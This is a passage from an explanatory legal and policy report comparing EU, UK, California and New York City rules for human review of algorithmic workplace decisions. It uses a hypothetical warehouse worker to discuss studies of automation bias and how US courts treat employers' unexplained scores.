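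These duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. They would cover a supervisor who uses an AI score as one factor among many, a case that Article 22 usually doesn't cover. The Act contains much less about individual decisions. Even if a warehouse trained its supervisors well, one of them could get Ruth's case wrong without breaking the oversight rules. The Act does require the employer to tell workers about the system before using it, and a worker seriously affected by a decision based on its output can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

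An employer that only counts absences may also be outside the Act, which is not meant to cover programs that carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that applies the attendance limit of eight seems to fit that description, unlike one that produces a machine-learning score out of 100.

Employers now have longer to prepare for the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In negotiations on the AI part of the omnibus, Parliament and the Council both chose 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include employment software, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The EU adopted that part on 29 June 2026, the Society for Computers & Law notes.

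### California's privacy regulations

The California privacy agency's definition of human involvement closely resembles the European guidelines. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. If one of these is missing, the business has used the technology in place of a person, and the regulations apply. A supervisor who studied Ruth's file but lacked the power to save her job would not count as human involvement.

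From January 2027 a business that lacks such a reviewer must tell workers about the technology before using it for significant decisions such as dismissal, and must explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who has the authority to overturn the decision and must consider what the worker submits. The appeal gives the worker a real chance to persuade someone, though only after the decision. The regulations bind only larger businesses and some that trade in personal data, so they do not cover public employers.

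The definition gives employers a choice. If the warehouse appoints a qualified reviewer for every dismissal, it has none of these duties, and Ruth gets a competent reviewer but no notice or appeal. A company that lets software decide has to provide notice and an appeal. Regulators probably hoped this would lead businesses to appoint real reviewers.

### SB 947

SB 947 sets duties according to how heavily the employer relied on the system, so it also covers decisions in which a qualified reviewer gave most weight to the score. It bans relying solely on the system's output. An employer that relied primarily on the output must corroborate it, notify the worker and, on request, give her a description of her data. If the output was only a minor factor, the law adds none of these duties.

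"Primarily" resembles the EU Court's phrase about drawing strongly on a score, since both cover decisions in which a person is involved but the software has most of the influence. A European employer that decides this way has made a prohibited automated decision, unless an exception applies, whereas a Californian employer has a duty to check and can lawfully dismiss the worker once it has done so.

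National Law Review expects litigation over the meaning of "primarily". The employer would be at a disadvantage because it bears the burden of proof once an enforcer shows that it used a system. A company that dismissed Ruth after a system flagged her would want a record of other reasons for the dismissal, preferably from before the flag. Without one, it would be safer to assume that the duties apply.

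SB 947 is broader than the privacy regulations in some ways. It covers cities, school districts and state agencies, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that it applies to employers of any size. But it leaves out independent contractors, so app-based drivers, who are perhaps the workers software manages most closely, have to rely on the privacy regulations.

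#### Chronic absence and protected leave

Suppose Ruth's warehouse is in California and it is September 2027. The company has bought software that compares each packer's pattern of absence with everyone else's and labels the worst cases "chronic", including Ruth's. The law covers this software because it uses data analytics to issue a classification. The HR manager has never met Ruth and has no other complaint about her. If the manager dismisses Ruth now, the company is relying at least primarily on the label, and probably solely.

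The manager therefore has to corroborate the decision. She may use the data behind the output, here the time-clock entries, or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The statute's examples of such information include supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews.

The word "or" matters because the manager could open only the time clock and reasonably believe that she had done what the law requires. She would find nine missed shifts on nine dates, just as the software counted them, and nothing in those entries would suggest a problem. National Law Review's example of protected leave depends on the reviewer opening the employee's file. CDF Labor Law tells employers that the reviewer "will need to" go through evaluations, files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That is good advice, but the statute says only that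 supporting information "may include" them.

The text supports a counterargument. The employer has to corroborate "the decision", which was to dismiss Ruth. Nine time-clock entries don't show that she deserves to lose her job, only that she was away nine times. The Labor Commissioner could insist on evidence for the dismissal itself, which would nearly always mean opening the file. But the next subdivision and the notice that the worker receives both refer to corroborating "the ADS output", so an employer could answer that checking the output is enough. The Commissioner or a court will have to choose between these readings, and the law's value to someone like Ruth depends heavily on that choice.

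Suppose the manager does open the file. She finds a doctor's certificate and the company's approval of protected medical leave for four of the nine shifts, and concludes that "chronic" is misleading. The company then may not use the output to discipline or dismiss Ruth, and it may not overrule the manager's conclusion.

If the manager had checked only the time-clock records, the dismissal would still have been unlawful. Federal and Californian leave law already forbid employers to count protected leave against a worker, and SB 947 separately prohibits using a system to violate employment law. But if the manager also opens the file, the company finds the mistake before Ruth loses her job. Otherwise she has to work out what happened and complain after she is dismissed.

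The manager's finding bars the company from using the output, but Ruth could still lose her job. A supervisor could read the time-clock entries himself, since the law excludes databases, and decide that her five remaining unprotected absences are too many. If the company had kept other packers with seven or eight, firing her would look like retaliation for taking leave. If it had not, the case is harder. The supervisor would never have looked at Ruth's record without the discredited label, and the statute doesn't specify whether a decision that begins this way still "uses" the output.

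#### What the worker is told

If the reviewer corroborates the label and the company dismisses the worker, it must give her a written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must be a separate document, written in plain language and in the language the company normally uses with its staff. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate against her. It must also state whom she can contact for more information and about her right to a description of her data.

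The notice doesn't have to include the reason for the dismissal, the score, the threshold, or what the reviewer looked at. To learn more, the worker has to ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, and the statute sets no deadline for the answer. For Ruth, the description might be a list of nine dates, which could be enough to spot the four treatment shifts. A packer dismissed over a score of 57 might receive figures for speed, errors and idle time with no explanation of how the software weighed them.

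The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June 2026 draft would have let a worker obtain a copy of the last twelve months of her data and learn the specific output, the corroborating information, the name of the vendor and product, and the contents of any completed impact assessment. It also required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", whereas the enacted law requires corroboration, which sounds less demanding. The cuts addressed employers' complaints about cost but left the worker much less able to test whether the review was real.

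SB 947 also doesn't require anyone to hear the worker. The reviewer can interview witnesses, and Ruth might be one, but the statute leaves that to the employer. The notice arrives with the dismissal, and the person named in it provides information but need not reconsider the decision. So the law does a good deal to address circumstances the system missed, provided the reviewer looks for them, but very little to give the worker someone to persuade. McNerney argued for the bill mainly on the ground that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", and its text reflects that focus on control.

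Enforcement may partly make up for this. CDF Labor Law expects remedies to include reinstatement as well as the $500 penalty, and the Labor Commissioner may order temporary relief during an investigation. The protection against retaliation also covers workers who only ask for their data. The need to prove corroboration is probably a bigger incentive for most employers, who will want their reviewers to write down what they checked.

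National Law Review calls California "perhaps the most restrictive state" on AI in employment decisions and lists Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and New York City among the other places that restrict automated employment tools.

### The rules compared

All six sets of rules assume that a reviewer should be able to reach a different result, but not all of them state this. SB 947 is the clearest exception, because it does not require the reviewer to have training or formal authority. But it gives her something close to a veto, since an employer cannot use output that she finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The European rules describe the reviewer much more carefully but say less about what happens when she disagrees with the automated result.

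| Rule and status in December 2026 | When it applies | Reviewer's authority | Reviewer's competence | Information to consider | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | To change the decision (guidelines) | Required (guidelines) | All relevant data (guidelines) | Information about the logic; usually a right to human intervention and to contest |
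| UK Articles 22A to 22D, in force | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Information about the decision; a right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest |
| Platform Work Directive, national laws in four states at the deadline | Any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract | To override the system, with protection from reprisals | Competence and training | Not listed, but replies must be well substantiated | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect; an answer to a review request within two weeks |
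| AI Act, employment duties from 2 December 2027 | High-risk AI used in hiring and managing workers | To disregard or reverse the output | Competence, training and support | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Notice before use; an explanation of the system's role on request |
| California privacy regulations, compliance from January 2027 | Significant decisions by larger businesses without qualifying human involvement | To make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | The output and any other relevant information | Notice before use; an opt-out or a human appeal; an explanation on request |
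| SB 947, from 1 July 2027 | Discipline or dismissal of employees that relies primarily on a system's output (sole reliance is banned) | None stated, but an adverse finding bars use of the output | None stated | The underlying data or other supporting information | Notice with the decision; a description of her own data on request; no duty to give reasons |

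## The case against relying on human reviewers and the experiments on how they behave

Article 22, the Platform Work Directive and SB 947 set different duties, but all depend on a reviewer noticing when the software is wrong. Critics of human review think this happens too rarely to rely on. They expect most reviewers to agree with the output and employers to make use of that agreement. A manager's signature is evidence that a decision was not solely automated, and if the decision turns out badly, the company can blame whoever signed. The critics would rather make employers test a system before using it, publish audits of its results and tell people that it is in use. They would ban some uses altogether.

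The most thorough version of the argument is about governments. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee public-sector algorithms, such as the risk scores American judges see when deciding whom to release before trial. The weakest policies restrict only decisions made solely by software, and Green thinks an agency can escape them by adding any nominal human step. Others require that a person be free to depart from the output. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight and set much the same conditions for it as the European guidelines on Article 22.

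Green objects that none of the conditions in the demanding policies reliably improves decisions. People who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of its output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. People who try to weigh everything still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm measures.

He notes that much of this applies outside government, but it fits employment imperfectly. A judge usually knows little about a defendant beyond what is in the papers, whereas Ruth's supervisor may have worked beside her for years and know things that no system recorded. But the supervisor works for the company that bought the software, and probably has more to lose than a judge does by rejecting the software's output.

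Green's argument about blame starts from a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief later blamed the investigation rather than the software. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the responsibility lay mainly with the people who chose to use it.

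The same thing could happen at Ruth's warehouse. A director buys the attendance software and sets the limit at eight, a supervisor approves forty names in an hour, and after a complaint the company disciplines the supervisor for not opening Ruth's file. Disciplining the supervisor would not usually protect the company in court, because an employer is responsible for decisions its supervisors make at work. But it could protect the director, and the vendor can say that its customer had a person checking.

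### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A supervisor who approves Ruth's dismissal with her leave certificate open on the desk makes an error of commission. A supervisor who doesn't notice that another packer has a friend clock in for him, because the software never flagged the packer, makes an error of omission. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't correct errors of omission.

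According to the research that Green reviews, automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify what the system reports. The EU's AI Act mentions the bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming it.

Reviewers can err by trusting a poor system too much or by departing from its advice. Green cites a trial in which London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American studies in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He thinks these departures made decisions worse.

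Green's explanation is that checking a prediction is harder than making one. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. This is persuasive for a score that estimates how likely a worker is to steal or quit, but much less so for Ruth's absences, because a supervisor can look up whether the company had approved leave for four of them. Most of the research on automation bias that critics cite is about predictions or recommendations, so it probably understates how well reviewers can check recorded facts.

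### Biased recommendations in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Washington and Indiana University, tested deference to AI in hiring. The researchers recruited 528 American adults online and asked them to screen résumés for 16 occupations ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two shared another background, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuited to the job and served as a test of attention.

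Each participant did one round without advice and then three with simulated AI recommendations, which could be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied the rates at which real language models had favoured white candidates. Under severe bias the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, participants with no recommendations gave white candidates two of the three places about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI severely favoured white candidates and fell to 9% when it severely favoured non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' rates did not differ significantly from the AI's.

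These figures show that bias can pass through a reviewer when each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. Someone who sees a handful of cases has little chance of noticing a pattern across hundreds, which is a good argument for auditing the system's results as a whole. The figures don't show that people accept obviously bad advice. The four serious candidates were equally good, so a participant who followed the AI saved time without choosing a worse candidate. Wilson and colleagues also excluded every round in which someone picked the unsuited candidate, which was 345 of the original 2,300.

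The participants were not professional recruiters, though previous hiring experience made no significant difference to their choices. The researchers found that taking an implicit association test first shifted choices towards candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but the direct comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant. The test is a timed sorting exercise that many companies use in bias training.

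More important for the law, the AI influenced some participants who later said its recommendations were poor or unimportant to them. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates still cut the chance of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called them unimportant, choices barely changed when the AI followed racial stereotypes but shifted by about 49 points when it went against them. A reviewer can therefore sincerely say that she gave the score little weight and be wrong.

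In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a sums test or played a game of trust, and participants earned more if the person they chose had done well.

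One group of deciders had no AI. A second received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it weighed each characteristic. These deciders had much of what Article 22 and the AI Act try to secure, including freedom to disagree and an explanation of the output. They were as likely to follow the generic system as the second group were to follow the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

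EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the work, wrote in an early summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which counts against reading this as blind obedience. Its later account (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow either system. Both statements can be true if overseers followed the two systems equally rarely. The problem then is that they did not distinguish good advice from bad and often brought their own preferences. About half had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants, and 60% that they preferred Germans. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because overseers overrode it to suit those preferences.

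In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. SB 947 gives some by specifying when an employer must discard an output.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from working recruiters is more favourable to human review. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Software suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could go through the list or ignore it and search the database by hand. They contacted an average of about 23 people per vacancy.

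Kaya and Bogers compared the chances that a woman's CV and a man's CV were selected, using a ratio in which 1 means equal chances. If the recruiters had simply contacted the software's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the suggestions and 0.854 for those who looked at them and then searched for more candidates.

The best ratio, 0.876, was for candidates whom recruiters found in their own searches after looking at the list. For candidates they took from the list, the ratio was 0.791, so they corrected some of the software's bias but still did slightly worse than colleagues who ignored the software. The reviewers at Jobindex could look beyond the software's suggestions, which a manager confirming a weekly list of flagged workers cannot do.

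Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often according to how hard the job seemed to fill, so the study was not a randomised experiment. Their choices could explain part of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, which may explain why the recruiters did better than the software. The software may have learned from choices that recruiters made when they could still see those details. Nobody knows which candidates got the jobs.

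### Managers who overrule a good test

The employers' argument that discretion makes hiring worse rests largely on *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), a study of 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and afterwards new workers stayed about 15% longer in the job. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires.

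Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. If managers had mainly been spotting something the test missed, their hires should have been at least as good. The finding is an average, so some exceptions may have been good, and the earlier version of the paper measured match quality only by how long people stayed.

This result supports trusting software only where somebody has shown that it works, as the staggered introduction of the test did here. The result is also about hiring, where a manager may know an applicant from one interview. A supervisor deciding on a dismissal has usually known the worker for much longer. None of the studies described here tested managers deciding whether to dismiss someone, the decision that SB 947 and the Platform Work Directive are most concerned with.

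### When review works better

Green accepts that better design might improve oversight. The most promising method he mentions is to make reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. A supervisor at the warehouse would rate Ruth's work from the parcel log and direct observation before learning that the software had scored Ruth 57. If the supervisor had rated Ruth's work as good, she would have a reason to ask why the two ratings differed.

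It may also matter whether software gives the reviewer information or a verdict. In experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. This is good evidence that the extra information helped, but it doesn't show how much the people involved contributed.

Staff can catch errors in some settings. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child welfare workers overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The county also requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green lists these requirements as worth testing, but a similar rule could do harm in a workplace. If an algorithm recommended dismissal, a busy manager would find it quicker to dismiss the worker than to keep her. SB 947 instead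 requires the employer to corroborate an output only if it wants to use it against the worker.

### What review leaves uncorrected

Suppose a delivery company has 20,000 workers, and 1% of them (200) commit fraud. Its detection software catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The software would look accurate, since it classifies almost 98% of the workforce correctly.

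The software correctly flags 180 people. It also flags 2% of the 19,800 honest workers, or 396 people. Of the 576 workers it flags, 69% have done nothing wrong, because there are so many honest workers that a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

The company then asks reviewers to look at every flag. The table assumes that they never let a real fraudster go.

| Share of false flags that reviewers catch | Honest workers they save | Honest workers the company removes | Share of all removals that are wrong |
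|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 396 | 69% |
| 5% | about 20 | about 376 | 68% |
| 50% | 198 | 198 | 52% |

Reviewers who catch 5% of the mistakes change almost nothing. Those who catch half save 198 people from losing their work, but more than half of the workers the company removes are still innocent.

Suppose also that two reviewers have 70 hours between them for the 576 cases, or about seven minutes a case. A reviewer might open a file and look for an obvious error in that time, but probably couldn't telephone the worker and check what she said. At twenty minutes a case, the job would take 192 hours.

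Improving the software would help more than the 5% reviewers do. If the company cut the false flag rate from 2% to 1%, the software would wrongly flag 198 people, as many as remain when reviewers catch half the mistakes at the 2% rate. Reviewers would have 378 cases to check and about eleven minutes for each. This is the best practical argument for testing before use, although it also shows that testing and review can work together.

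The vendor has to test the software on a sample with about the same rate of fraud as the workforce. If it tested the same software on a sample in which half the people were fraudsters, about 98% of the flags would be correct. A company that relied on that figure would find that most of the flags among its own workers were wrong.

A low override rate, the usual evidence of rubber-stamping, is also ambiguous. Reviewers who catch 5% of the false flags overrule about 20 of 576 flags, or 3%. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, and in this example that would be correct. But if nearly all the flags were right, an override rate of 3% might be too high. To tell a careless reviewer from a good system, a judge also needs an independent measure of how often the system is wrong.

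### Testing and bans

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to publish the justification for public review and approval. The agency would have to show that the algorithm performs the task accurately and fairly, and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. He would prohibit some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software was.

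For the remaining uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can mostly decide alone if the decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm to help them only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

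Dismissal usually needs discretion, because someone has to judge explanations like Ruth's about her bus route. Applied to her warehouse, Green's test would require the company to keep the score from her supervisor until it could show that supervisors dismissed people more fairly with it than without it. Employers could object that this holds software to a much higher standard than the law sets for a supervisor's unaided judgment, which is true in the United States. But the test shows that someone can criticise human oversight without wanting less human judgment. Green objects to using a person to excuse software that the agency should not have adopted.

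### New York City's Local Law 144

The main American attempt to regulate hiring software through audits and disclosure is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It covers software used in hiring and promotion, so it would not help Ruth contest a dismissal. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that an employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool, including which qualifications and characteristics it evaluates.

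The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people in one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The auditor calculates it by sex and by race or ethnicity. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the tool passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women to a recruiter, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

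Under a common rule of thumb from federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, but anyone who wanted to bring a disparate impact claim could use that ratio as evidence. That gives employers a reason to argue that the law doesn't cover them.

An employer can most easily argue that the law does not apply by pointing to the people involved in the decision. The law covers a tool only where its output serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment. If recruiters treat the score as one of several factors and give it no more weight than any other,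 the employer owes no audit or notice under this law.

The employer makes that assessment itself. Recruiters who believe they treat the score as a minor factor will say so, and the University of Washington experiment suggests some of them will be wrong. Wilson said in GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test* that exempting hiring processes that include a human could make selections more biased, because people sometimes trust technology more than they trust other people.

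Few companies published audit results at first. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black wrote in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips from lawyers and auditors, and his publication's own searches, had found public results from only five companies. A company with no audit on its website may not use such software, may use it and believe itself exempt, or may be breaking the law.

The latest official audit of enforcement, which State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published in December 2025, ran into this problem. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit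 of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the auditors' description of enforcement as "ineffective" and mentions faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. These employers matter most because applicants who never learn of a tool have no reason to complain about it. The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' 13 recommendations. Better enforcement should catch employers that plainly break the law, but it would not reach those that are exempt because a person weighs the tool's score alongside other factors.

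The comptroller's figures don't show how many employers rely on that exemption, so they can't settle whether the city's main problem is the narrow definition or weak enforcement. They do weaken the argument of the more optimistic critics of human review, since audits and disclosure also fail when nobody checks them. Even a perfect audit would miss some injustices. An impact ratio compares groups, so it would not reveal that a tool had rejected one applicant based on someone else's record.

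Illinois's approach may be harder to avoid. Amendments to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require notice and prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New York could close its exemption by requiring an audit whenever the person deciding sees a tool's score, however much weight they claim to give it. That would cover many tools that only assist recruiters, and Newsom vetoed SB 7 in California partly because its notice rules were similarly broad.

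## Whether employers can explain a decision the software made

Ruth would have to ask the company why she scored 57, because no bias audit would explain her score. If the company bought its scoring software from a vendor, it may not know the reason.

A judge hearing Ruth's claim wants to know why she was dismissed. If the employer says "She missed nine shifts and our limit is eight", anyone can check that against a calendar. If it says "She scored 57 and our limit is 60", Ruth needs to know which facts the software used to calculate the score before she can dispute it.

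### Where explanations fail

Suppose Ruth's lawyer asks the HR manager who signed the dismissal letter what Ruth did to score 57. The manager doesn't know how much speed, errors and idle time each counted towards the score, so she can't say whether Ruth was slow, careless or often away from her station. Ruth would answer each accusation differently, perhaps blaming a broken conveyor for the idle minutes and badly labelled shelves for the errors.

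The manager could ask the vendor, but the vendor may refuse because the weights are what it sells, and its contract may allow it to refuse. If it does, the employer can truthfully tell the court that it doesn't have the information.

Suppose the vendor does cooperate. The company dismissed Ruth in September, and in March her lawyer asks about her score. By then the vendor has updated the model twice and the company has raised its limit to 65. An engineer puts Ruth's September data into the March version and gets 63, which doesn't explain her original score of 57. The engineer can rerun the original calculation if the company kept the September version, the data and the old limit, but not if it kept only the score. Even the data that California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep may be of little use without the version of the model that processed it.

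A successful reconstruction can contradict the reason the employer already gave. The manager wrote "low productivity" in the letter because she assumed that a low score meant this. The engineer now finds that Ruth lost most of her points for errors. American courts often treat a change of explanation as evidence of pretext, so the company may look dishonest even though its manager had only guessed.

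Even an engineer may be unsure why a complex model gave a particular score. Explanation tools often work by changing the inputs and recording how the score changes, and two tools can rank the same inputs differently by importance. To give a consistent account, the company would need to get the explanation before writing the letter about the decision, and keep a copy.

### The rule that a reason must be specific

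The Supreme Court set the American standard in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), which FindLaw reproduces. A state agency passed over a woman for project director and later dismissed her in a reorganisation. Its executive director testified that she and the two others he dismissed did not work well together. The appeals court required the agency to prove its reasons and to show that the people it preferred were better qualified.

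The Supreme Court unanimously held that both demands were too much for the second of the three steps in a disparate treatment case. But the employer's reason must be "clear and reasonably specific" so that the worker has a fair opportunity to show that it is a pretext. The employer must also introduce the reason through admissible evidence, not just a lawyer's argument.

The rule is not very demanding, but some employers fail to meet it. In *Figueroa v. Pompeo* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case of a State Department employee who had missed a promotion. The department cited the general criteria its evaluators used and his ranking in the middle of the field. According to Midpage's *Richard Figueroa v. Michael Pompeo*, the court found this insufficient because the department had not explained how the evaluators applied their subjective criteria to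 him. The court revived his intentional discrimination claim but rejected his separate claim that the promotion process had a disparate impact.

The Fifth Circuit's *Alvarado v. Texas Rangers* (2007) is closer to Ruth's case because the employer relied on numbers. According to the court, Sergeant Juanita Alvarado competed with 145 others for ten posts in the Rangers, an elite state police unit. Six interviewers scored her between 300 and 390 out of 500. The personnel office dropped the highest and lowest scores, averaged the rest to get 347.5, and added her exam mark and her points for service and education. She came twenty-ninth, and the top ten, all men, got the jobs.

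Anyone can repeat that arithmetic, but it doesn't show why one captain gave her 300. Alvarado argued that the scores were not a legally sufficient reason. The court agreed and sent the case back because the employer had not explained the interviewers' marks. Mindy Chapman's *In interviews, be wary of using 'points only' scoring system* describes a similar ruling about a 60-year-old security guard who lost two promotions to younger candidates. Chapman advises managers to write down why each candidate received each score.

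Employers can easily meet the standard. The Fifth Circuit accepted a Mississippi school district's explanation that an applicant for principal had interviewed badly, because the interviewers said she had not answered precisely and their evaluation sheets described her answers as too long and rambling. These opinions were subjective, but the applicant could respond to them.

People made the assessments in all these cases, so applying them to software requires some inference. The reason for the rule seems to apply fully, since Ruth can't test an unexplained 57 for pretext any more than Alvarado could test an unexplained 300. An employer could answer that courts distrust unexplained interview marks because an interviewer can hide a prejudice in them, whereas its software measured everyone in the same way. That argument is reasonable for a parcel count but weaker for a score when nobody will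 disclose why its makers chose the inputs and weights.

### Two explanations of one dismissal

Suppose the warehouse tells the court: "Ms Ruth's performance did not meet expectations. Our workforce analytics platform gave her an overall score of 57, which was below the required standard." The company could say the same about any packer it dismissed. The explanation doesn't identify a fault or a period, so Ruth has nothing to check. Some judges might accept it, since the burden at this step is light, but the company would be taking a serious risk under *Figueroa* and *Alvarado*.

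Now suppose the company has kept a log and can produce this record for August.

| Measure | What the log shows | Points available | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 78 parcels an hour, against a target of 110 | 50 | 24 |
| Errors | 9 wrong parcels in every 1,000 | 30 | 21 |
| Idle time | 41 minutes a shift | 20 | 12 |
| Total | | 100 | 57 |

A supervisor testifies that he opened the parcel log and asked Ruth about the figures. She told him the conveyor had stopped twice. He found the stoppages in the maintenance records, removed those minutes and recalculated her idle time, which brought her to 59. The company had used a limit of 60 since January and dismissed all six packers who fell below it that month.

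This explanation would almost certainly meet the *Burdine* standard. Ruth can also use it. If the scanner had credited some of her parcels to the packer beside her, she might recognise 78 an hour as too low and ask for the scans. She can also find out whether a seventh packer scored 58 and stayed. A British tribunal would understand what the company had done, but it might still think it unreasonable to dismiss someone for a single point.

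The two explanations could come from identical software, but only the second company stored the inputs and limits and had someone look at them before deciding.

### How a score becomes evidence

*Burdine* requires admissible evidence, so the company needs a witness or a document that can put Ruth's score before the court. Which witness it needs depends on what it wants to prove.

An employer that wants to show only what the manager believed can have her testify that she opened the dashboard and saw the figure 57. The figure doesn't have to be right for this purpose. Employers would usually support the honest belief defence this way, unless the software sent the letter itself.

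To prove that Ruth really was slow, the company has to show that its records are trustworthy. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement a person made outside the hearing that a party offers as true. Many courts hold that a reading a machine generates by itself is not hearsay, because no person made it. A supervisor's typed note that Ruth "refused an instruction" is hearsay if the company offers it to prove that she refused. The court can still admit the note as a business record if someone with knowledge made it around the time of the event, the company regularly makes such notes, and a records custodian or another qualified witness confirms this. Even then, the judge may exclude the note if Ruth shows that it is unreliable.

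The company also has to show that the printout is what the company says it is. Under the federal rules, it can do this with evidence that describes the computer process behind the printout and shows that the process gives accurate results. Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to provide this evidence in a written certificate instead of in court, as long as the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it. The HR manager is rarely qualified to do so. A systems administrator could vouch for the time clock, but probably only the vendor's engineer could vouch for the score.

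If the company also argues that a score of 57 identifies a poor packer, it will usually need an expert who can defend the method. The vendor's secrecy then becomes a problem for the employer as well as for Ruth, because the people best able to support the score don't want to answer questions about it. Judges can reduce this problem by letting only the lawyers and experts see the confidential material.

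Lawyers often agree to admit computer records, so many scores probably reach the judge untested. British employment tribunals don't apply strict rules on admissibility, so they would hear about the score and decide how much weight to give it.

### Houston's teachers and the secret score

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in the Southern District of Texas considered an employer's use of scores it couldn't check. The school district had rated teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and placed the teacher in one of five bands, from "well above" to "well below". Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014.

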